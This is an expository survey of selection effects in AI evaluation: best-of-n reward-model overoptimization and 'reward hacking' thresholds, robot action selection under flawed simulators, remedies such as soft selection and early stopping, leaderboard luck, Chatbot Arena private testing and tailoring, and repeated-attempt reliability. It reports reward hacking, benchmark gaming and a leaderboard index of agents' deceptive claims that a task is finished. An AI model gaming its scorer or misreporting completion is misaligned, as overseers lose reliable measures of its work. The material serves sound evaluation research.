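Copiers don't always take on all of a leader's risk. *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI-focused hedge fund lost 67% in July 2026. A portfolio that copied the fund's disclosed stock holdings through the app Autopilot lost only about 30% that month because, unlike the fund, it did not use borrowed money. More than 5,000 small investors continued to copy the holdings despite the fund's loss.

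## Controlled tests: picking the best of many model outputs

Fund records don't show whether investors picked risky managers or managers changed their behavior to attract investors. Best-of-n tests avoid this problem because every output comes from the same unchanged model. Researchers draw a large pool of outputs, score them all, and calculate the average quality of the highest-scoring output among n for each value of n. If that quality falls as n grows, the selection must be responsible.

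### The standard experiment

The test needs an imperfect scorer to pick an output and a better scorer to grade it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for later work in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grades would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the *gold model*, and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, the *proxy models*, on the gold model's choices between pairs of outputs. A proxy model then picked the output it scored highest out of n, and the gold model graded that output.

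As n grew, the proxy's score for the winner kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. A simple formula fits the gold score:

gain in quality = αd − βd², where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far picking the best of n shifts the outputs away from what the model usually writes, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). But d grows very slowly with n, from 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000, so it can take a great many draws before the gain starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000.

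The winner's curse alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, the shrinkage formula would apply and the winner's true quality would keep rising with n. Real errors must therefore break one of these assumptions, for example by having fatter tails or favoring a particular kind of bad output.

More training data for the proxy raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 8,192 outputs for each of 128 prompts. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the largest gain each one achieved at any n. This peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. From the smallest training set to the largest, √(ln M) increases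 by only 40%. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. Their theory suggests that developers should let ln n grow only in step with ln M.

In both studies, "true quality" means the opinion of a larger model. Many newer tests use problems whose answers a program can check.

### Faults at the top of the score range

Whether more draws help depends on how good the highest-scoring outputs really are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a formula that makes this exact:

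average quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The variable u is an output's percentile by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at that percentile. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ describes how likely the winner of n draws is to come from that percentile. With one draw, the winner is equally likely to come from any percentile. With 10 draws, it comes from the top tenth 65% of the time, and with 100, it comes from the top hundredth 63% of the time.

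A fault that affects only the highest-scoring outputs can therefore go unnoticed when n is small, just as a rare exploit can. If the top-scoring 1% of outputs are worthless, the winner among five outputs is one of them only about 5% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can lower the winner's average quality by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. This limit stays small until n approaches 1/δ.

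The best n can be much smaller than 1/δ. If quality otherwise rises evenly from 0 to 1 with the score percentile, the winner's average quality peaks at 0.81 when n is about 10 and falls to 0.36 at n = 100. After about 10 draws, another draw adds so little quality that even a small risk of picking a worthless output outweighs the gain.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point beyond which stronger selection lowers true quality. It describes four possible patterns as n grows: quality can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states a theorem that rules out more complicated patterns.

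As worded, the theorem is too general. If Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, quality dips near the top of the score range and recovers at the very top. The winner's average quality is 0.55 at n = 4, 0.45 at n = 25 and 0.58 at n = 100. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, that the curve of quality against n can't have more turns than Q has. If Q has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first fall in true quality. Otherwise, quality might recover at larger n.

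### When incorrect answers have the wider spread

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether best-of-n favors variance. The paper divides a model's answers to a problem into correct and incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring answer is correct. With few draws, this depends mostly on which group scores higher on average. With many draws, it depends on which group has more extremely high scores. If scores follow bell curves, that is the group with the wider spread.

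Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

The reason is the same as for the steady and volatile agents. Above a score of 6, incorrect answers are more than 40 times as common as correct ones.

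Yano and colleagues estimate where the incorrect answers catch up:

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

In this example, n* is e², or about 7, close to the actual peak at 5. The formula applies only if correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the wider spread. If the spreads are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, more draws keep helping. If correct answers have the wider spread, enough draws will favor them even if their mean is lower.

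The researchers confirmed these patterns in simulations and then examined real answers. Six reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. The paper summarizes each reward model's scores on three pairings of a test and a model, which gives 18 summaries. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the wider spread in 16. On individual problems, both were true in 71% of cases.

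A wider spread doesn't always cause harm at a practical n. On grade-school math problems, one small reward model gave correct answers a mean score of 4.2 (variance 1.9) and incorrect answers a mean score of 1.1 (variance 5.3), for which the formula gives an n* of about 280. On harder math problems answered by a weaker model, the same reward model's variances were 9.6 and 11, so close that n* has nearly 50 digits. Both estimates are rough because the means and variances are pooled across many problems.

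Variance can also exaggerate the danger, because it counts low scores as well as high ones, and best-of-n picks only high-scoring answers. In all six summaries for the grade-school problems, incorrect answers' scores had a longer tail below the average than above it, so part of their wide spread came from very low scores.

These results show selection favoring a group of outputs whose scores vary more, not an agent that takes more risk. The same model wrote all the answers, and each answer is already right or wrong when the reward model scores it. A developer who picks a wrong answer ends up with a bad answer, but the model hasn't changed.

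### How often real reward models fail

In Yano and colleagues' data, average accuracy kept rising with more draws. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192, but in the cases the researchers classed as reward hacking, it fell from 16% to 5%. Gains on other problems outweighed this fall, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed it.

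Gui and colleagues also found that failures were rare. They examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 outputs per prompt. In 6 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, all involving writing code, the top eighth of outputs by score were worse than the average output. One of these reward models did best when choosing between 2 outputs and had lost 6 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others did best with a single output, where there is no selection, and lost between 8 and 17 points.

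This test covers only small numbers of outputs. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores would affect the best of 32 outputs about 3% of the time, so it could easily have gone unnoticed.

It's also hard to predict a failure from the scores alone. Gui and colleagues tried to predict which pairings would benefit from a limit on n. The spread of the top scores predicted this no better than chance. Checking the true quality of the top scorers worked better, but the reward model's overall ranking accuracy predicted failures almost as well.

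Best-of-n can do worse than random choice even when the scorer ranks outputs well overall. This sometimes happened in simulations where scores had bell-curve errors that were larger for worse outputs, as when scores for incorrect answers are more spread out. In one such case, the scorer's ranking accuracy was 83%.

### Robot actions with over-optimistic scores

The same problem can arise when the outputs are physical actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into commands for a robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted where each sequence would lead and scored it for safety and progress, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one. The whole experiment was simulated and covered 60 cases, such as placing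 an apple or avoiding a person's hand. The researchers ran each case ten times at each of six values of n from 1 to 75.

The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator that scored the actions. One version added random errors of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They then rescored the chosen actions with an accurate simulator.

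| Scorer and n | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Flawed simulators, n = 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate simulator, n = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection with the flawed simulators achieved only about half of the possible gain in safe completion and about a fifth of the possible reduction in rule-breaking.

In some groups of tasks, choosing from more candidates made results worse. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks near a person fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When it responded too weakly, violations in a banana-placing task rose from four of ten runs at n = 5 to eight of ten at n = 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples because they showed the problem clearly, so they may overstate the typical effect.

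Better evidence comes from a comparison that held the situations and the proposed actions fixed. For the version with errors in object positions, the researchers saved all 75 proposals at each decision. They then applied a stricter rule, which discards every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe and takes the highest-scoring one that remains. The rule chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions when applied to the first 5 proposals, and at 161 when applied to all 75.

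The proposals and situations were identical, so only having more proposals to choose from can explain the increase. With more proposals, the rule had more chances to select an unsafe action that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe and productive. A stricter filter based on the same simulator would not catch these actions.

The policy that proposed the actions never changed, so this is again selection among outputs. But it shows that over-optimistic scores can lead to dangerous behavior as well as wrong answers.

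### Softer selection

One remedy is to rely less on the highest score. *Soft best-of-n* chooses among the n outputs at random, with each output's chance proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every output is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If two outputs score 1 and 0, for example, the method picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at λ = 2.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When this reversal covered the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50.

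They then trained small reward models on a larger one's preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection reached the peak quality and avoided the later decline. But when favoring higher scores always reduced quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

The same researchers also tried making n random. Their method draws one output plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, then keeps the one with the highest score. Selection is almost as strong as with a fixed n. With 10 draws on average, the winner's mean score percentile is 90.1, compared with 90.9 for exactly 10 draws. Adjusting only the average n gives nearly the best possible trade-off between raising the score and staying close to the model's usual outputs. True quality still rose and then fell as the average n grew, so this method needs a limit too.

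To find the best λ or the best average n, developers need a sample of outputs whose true quality they know. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these quality scores from a stronger but more expensive scorer. If that scorer has the same faults as the cheaper one, developers won't detect them during tuning.

On the robot tasks, soft selection gave modest gains at n = 75. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. When it responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. With errors in object positions, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Khattar and colleagues tried four settings on the same 600 runs, and each gain reported here comes from a favorable one, so these results probably overstate the benefit slightly, as the winner's curse predicts. The best setting also differed between the three kinds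 of error, and a developer may not know which kind a real scorer makes.

They also changed the score's weights for safety and progress. On the hardest tasks near a person, combining the new weights with soft selection raised safe completion at n = 75 to 43 of 50 runs, compared with 34 for soft selection alone. But across a wider set of tasks, the new weights barely helped when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and made both safety and completion worse when the arm responded too weakly.

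### Penalties for uncertain scores

A reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on, and a larger n produces more such outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n can be a poor choice and proposes a more pessimistic rule, which limits how far the selected outputs can differ from the generating model's usual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that rule too conservative. It stops quality from falling as n grows, but it rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

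Their alternative penalizes each output separately. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical outputs. This network's error is larger on unusual outputs, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward model's score. An unusual output is then selected only if its original score is high enough to make up for the penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a small language model and up to n = 512 answers per question. They trained the second network only on grade-school math problems, so the other two tests measure how well the penalty works on unfamiliar material. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

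| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On the familiar problems, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised its peak. On the varied reasoning test, accuracy with the combined score still fell by 7.5 points. On both unfamiliar tests, choosing the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model worked better than the combined score, because the reward model's rankings were poor enough to make the choice worse.

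Accuracy also depends on how much weight the penalty gets. On grade-school math at n = 512, accuracy was 81.0% when the penalty had 80% of the weight and 72.5% when it had 20%. The best weight depends on how reliable the reward model is, which a developer may not know for a new task. Because the method favors familiar answers, it might reject a correct answer that takes an unusual approach. Part of its success may come from choosing answers in the required format, which distinguished the winning answer in one of the paper's examples.

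### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer outputs. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts in each pairing to decide whether to limit n, and the other half to test the decision. Compared with always using n = 32, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points across all 65 pairings and 9.2 points in the six bad pairings. A form of soft selection did about as well, with gains of 0.7 and 9.2 points. Setting the limit requires outputs of known quality, and the limit can't protect against faults that appear only beyond n = 32.

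Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 draws, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other group has the wider spread, the rule estimates n* and stops once the number of draws reaches it. The table shows the results when the planned n was 8,192.

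| Reward model | Accuracy on all problems, without and with the rule | Accuracy in reward-hacking cases, without and with the rule | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3%, 37.3% | 3.7%, 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5%, 37.6% | 17.9%, 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5%, 39.4% | 4.9%, 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (RewardBench 2) | 34.3%, 35.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saved between a fifth and a third of the draws with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But in the reward-hacking cases, it recovered only part of the accuracy lost at large n. Without the rule, accuracy in these cases was 19% at n = 32 with the Llama reward model. At intermediate values of n, the rule sometimes reduced overall accuracy slightly because it stopped on problems where more draws would have helped.

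The rule can also treat incorrect answers as correct. If the incorrect answers have the higher mean and the narrower spread, more draws would eventually favor the correct answers, but the rule may stop before then. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. If the rule acted only when the two means were at least one point apart, that would fall to 0.4%, but the rule would miss about a fifth of the cases in which stopping could help.

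## Audits of public leaderboards

Unlike best-of-n tests, which select among one model's outputs, public leaderboards compare models and agents from rival developers. The top entry may rank first partly by luck. Its developer may have tried many versions and published only the best result, or tailored the model to the people or software judging the answers.

### How much of the top score is luck

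Xu and colleagues estimated how much luck had inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified without running any model again. They started from a table showing which of the 500 problems each of the 173 entries had solved, and then followed these steps:

1. Draw 268 problems at random from the 500, allowing the same problem to come up more than once.
2. Rank all 173 entries by their scores on the draw.
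3. Take the entry in first place, and subtract its score on all 500 problems from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because luck affects a score on 500 problems less than a score on 268.

The difference in step 3 is usually positive, because an entry is more likely to come first on a draw that happens to suit it. The estimate for first place was 1.12 points. Two entries shared first place, so Xu and colleagues averaged the estimates for first and second place. The average is the 0.9 points mentioned earlier, which lowers both scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

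They drew fewer than 500 problems because the gaps on the published leaderboard are partly luck. If one entry leads another by half a point through luck, that lead favors it in every draw. Smaller draws are noisier, so a small lead has less effect on the order, while a large one still usually decides it.

In simulated leaderboards where the true quality of every entry was known, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction cut this to 0.21 points, or to 0.46 if each draw had as many problems as the full test. A form of shrinkage left an error of 1.10 points, probably because the 173 entries differ so much in quality that the formula barely adjusts any score, even though the leaders are close together.

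Xu and colleagues also checked the method on real results from 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the leader on one half and scored it again on the other, and did this 200 times. The gap between the leader's two scores averaged 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Half-length tests are noisier, so leaders' scores are less inflated on the full benchmarks. The correction worked less well on some small benchmarks, such as a 50-task test of following instructions, where it reduced the gap from 7.8 points to 3.2.

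The table shows the estimated inflation on six of the full benchmarks. The last column counts the entries that the test can't clearly separate from the leader.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Inflation of the top score, in points | Entries in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
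| SWE-bench Multilingual, software problems | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench, prompts from real users | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

These include the largest and smallest of the 14 estimates. Small tests tend to have more inflation, and halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. But the telecom test has little inflation even with only 114 tasks, because its leader was far enough ahead that luck rarely changed the winner.

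### Ranges instead of ranks

The same draws show how uncertain each rank is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the entry in third place came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also reported a *rank interval* for each entry, which is its range of positions across the draws, excluding the best 10% and worst 10%. Both leaders' intervals run from 1st to 6th.

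They then grouped entries into tiers by going down the leaderboard and adding each entry to the current tier as long as all the intervals in it still shared at least one position. This put 13 entries in the top tier. That tier grows to 29 with wider intervals that leave out only 1% of results in total, and shrinks to 4 if problems from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together for a given entry. The estimated inflation hardly changes under that assumption, so it is more reliable than the top tier's size of 13.

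Seven of the 13 record-setting gains in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Such small gains are weak evidence of progress. If one model's true score is 50% and another's is 50.5%, the worse model gets the higher score on a 500-problem test about 43% of the time. The seven records may not have been luck, though, because the 0.9 points is an estimate for the leaders in February 2026, and the previous record holders' scores were probably inflated too.

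### Flawed tests and remembered solutions

The corrected score of 78.3% still includes any errors in the test itself. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. Its article *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, usually tests that reject correct solutions. For example, one test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions.

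That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the leaders' 79.2%.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. The problems come from public software projects, and developers often train models on the same code. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The test for one of these problems required a setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the software's release notes.

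Remembering a solution is a shortcut, even if the developer never intended it, so retesting an agent on the same 500 problems can't reveal it. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group's own tests block internet access and delete each project's later history so that agents can't look up the human solution. These steps don't remove solutions that a model learned in training.

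### Submitting many versions

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt and picks the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into scores, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of head-to-head votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one's score, much as a fund company tries out several funds privately and opens only the best performer to the public. In March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, Meta was privately testing 27 versions on the main leaderboard. Google tested 10 between January and March. The researchers identified the owners by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some of these counts may be wrong. Several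 of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The paper simulates a company that tests several versions and keeps the one with the highest score, but its estimates of the benefit are inconsistent. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, while another puts it at about 50 points for 20. They can't both be right, because testing more versions can't reduce the expected gain.

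In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the site's operator, disputed the simulation. It said the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. It estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this boost shrinks as new votes arrive.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Choosing the top scorer among many versions finds one that is both luckier and better than average. Suppose ten versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the error in each measured score also has a standard deviation of 10. The top score will then be about 22 points above the versions' average, with 11 due to luck and 11 to real quality. New votes would remove only the luck. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, but a company that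 tests ten versions still has an advantage over an equally good rival that tests one.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error. If the published margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap isn't surprising. But a company that could choose which score to publish would still gain from the error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Those margins also overlap slightly, so the experiment can't show how much of that gap was real.

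How quickly a score loses the excess it gained from luck depends on which votes are counted. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and every vote counts equally, another 2,000 votes would reduce the excess to about 7 points. A score calculated only from votes cast after the selection would have no excess. In either case, the model has to keep receiving votes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, so any excess left in their scores would have remained.

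If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to label its score "provisional" until the released version had 2,000 new votes after release. LMArena, now called Arena, still allows private testing. According to its *FAQ*, companies test different numbers of versions under codenames, and a version's score goes on the public leaderboard if the company releases that version and it meets Arena's policy. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing the score of every version tested and limiting each company to, for example, three versions at a time, but neither rule appears in the FAQ.

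### Tailoring a model to the judges

A developer can also tune a model to please voters without making it better at other tasks. In the best-known case, Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Chatbot Arena but released a different version of Llama 4 for download. Willison (2025) quotes a statement by Chatbot Arena's operator that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

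The score may have accurately measured the version people voted on, but people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model. More votes from the same public would probably not have exposed this problem.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on leaderboard data. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, but varied the share from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 prompts from Arena users.

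| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't improve. LMArena objected that this experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the model was only tailored to the leaderboard. Answering ordinary users' questions better is a real improvement for those users, and there is little reason to expect it to raise scores on a knowledge test.

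Private testing can make it easier to tailor a model to the leaderboard, because each added version collects more of the public's prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Users also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

Arena corrects for some of its voters' biases. Users can vote in the middle of an ordinary chat, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena now adjusts its scores for both biases, but it can only correct for biases that someone has noticed.

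### Whether leaderboards favor variable models

None of these audits shows that leaderboards favor models whose results vary more. Xu and colleagues reused each entry's recorded answers, so they measured how scores depend on which problems were on the test, but not how an entry would do on a second attempt. Singh and colleagues studied how companies select versions, but didn't compare how much the versions' results varied.

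A leaderboard can in principle favor volatile agents over steady ones with the same average score, as described earlier. Suppose 50 steady agents always solve the same 375 of 500 pass-or-fail problems, while 50 volatile agents have a 75% chance of solving each problem. Every agent averages 75%. If each runs once, the steady agents all score exactly 75%, while the volatile agents' scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The best volatile agent will score about 79%, so a volatile agent will almost certainly rank first.

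On a real leaderboard, most agents differ in average quality by much more than 1.9 points, which makes this effect less important. It could still decide the order among leaders within a point of one another. To find out, researchers would need to run every entry several times and check whether the entries that ranked highest on a single run vary more than others with the same average.

Variability can also hurt an agent's rank. On the expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench*, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 and 0.70 on the same runs. A leaderboard that used only the first run would put Qwen far ahead of Gemini, and using only the third would reverse the order.

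### Scores from repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can measure reliability directly. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called *pass@k*, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its chance of solving it every time, called *pass^k*, is p^k. The table compares two agents. The first always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and the second has a 50% chance of solving each task.

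| Score | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five | 50% | 97% |
| Five successes in five | 50% | 3% |

Both agents have the same single-attempt average. The erratic agent is more useful to someone who can check five answers and keep a correct one, but the steady agent is better for sending emails or making payments, where a failed attempt may be impossible to undo.

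Real agents can differ almost as widely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved the largest share of tasks at least once, 93.9%, but its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times in a row was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated rate of 20 straight successes, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on this measure, so at least three of the four models that beat it on average were less reliable.

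Ranking models by their best attempt can favor a much less reliable model. Ranking them by their average is less risky, and the most successful models are often consistent too. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models five times on 467 tasks involving long sequences of calls to other software. For the leading models, the share of tasks solved all five times was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate. For the smaller gpt-5.4-mini, the gap was 26.3 points.

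This is some evidence against leaderboards favoring variable models. But a model that nearly always succeeds can't vary much, and averaging five attempts had already removed some of the luck that might favor an erratic model. The model that solved the most tasks at least once, deepseek-v4-flash, was only average in consistency.

Some agents are much less consistent than others on the same tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeated runs gave different results on 18% of 50 tasks for one agent and 46% for another. In a set of 87 tasks, the less consistent agent solved 24 at least once in five attempts, but only 12 every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that the share of coding tasks solved at least once in three attempts was often two to three times the share solved every time.

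Measuring small differences takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Repeated runs are expensive, but some leaderboards now require them. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard accepts only entries with at least five attempts per task.

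Even a score meant to measure reliability can favor agents that make more mistakes. Arena launched a leaderboard in June 2026 that scored agents partly on how quickly they recovered after a failed command. An agent that never failed got no credit, so in October Arena replaced this measure with the number of failures per command. It had already changed a similar measure that rewarded agents for fixing mistakes after a user corrected them, but not for avoiding the mistakes.

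In October, Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is finished. Buyers can use it to count rule-bending against an agent instead of selecting only on success.

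## Repeated selection: checkpoints, evolved agents and evolved programs

Leaderboards rank finished models, but developers also select during development. They choose among checkpoints, or run a loop that rewrites an agent and keeps whichever version scores higher. These choices are usually based on a *validation score*, which is the score on questions the developer reserves for this purpose.

### A single choice among training runs

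Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce noticeably different models if they start from different random *seeds*. The seed determines details such as some of the starting weights and the order of the training data. In an experiment described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed made scores vary by about twice the 1,000-question test's sampling error of ±3.4 points. Developers therefore have good reason to train several copies and keep the best.

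Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. They then compared it with the middle-ranked seed on data that differed from the validation data.

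Across ten designs, the chosen seed's test error was 0.8 percentage points lower on average, but the median improvement was only 0.3 points. For one design, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the middle one. The choice of design mattered much more, since the best design's error was nearly 4 points lower than a simple linear probe's.

The seed with the best test score beat the median seed by about 2.1 points on average, so choosing seeds by validation score achieved a little over a third of the apparent possible gain. The real possible gain was probably smaller, because the best test score among 100 seeds is also partly luck.

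Most of the average improvement came from two designs whose results varied widely between seeds. Choosing a seed cut their errors by 3.1 and 2.3 percentage points. Variance was useful here because the seeds differed in real quality, not just in score. But even the chosen versions had errors of 4.5% and 5.4%, compared with about 2.5% for the best of the steadier designs.

How much of a gain survives also depends on the test. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) examined models that recognize emotions from brain recordings. When all the recordings came from the same session, choosing among more checkpoints mainly raised the score on the recordings used to choose them. When the models were tested on a new session, one type of model kept part of the gain on other recordings in all three datasets. The two setups differed in several other ways, so the new session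 may not be the reason. In the 75 training runs that Chang and colleagues analyzed, almost none of the gain survived.

Zeng and colleagues cite a 2010 paper on this problem by Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot. The paper is about overfitting in model selection, which happens when a developer picks a model that does better on the validation questions than on new ones.

### Evolved agents that did not improve

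In agent evolution, the winner of one round is the starting point for the next, so mistakes can add up. *The Resolution Hypothesis*, in which Zeng and colleagues audited evaluation shortcuts, also contains the largest test of whether evolved agents really improve. The researchers tested seven evolution methods on six models, in 1,030 runs and over 2.1 million attempts at test tasks. Four of the methods write text for the agent, such as prompts, notes from past tasks or *skills* (instructions for certain kinds of work). The other three change the agent's tools, instructions or code. None of the seven changes the model's weights.

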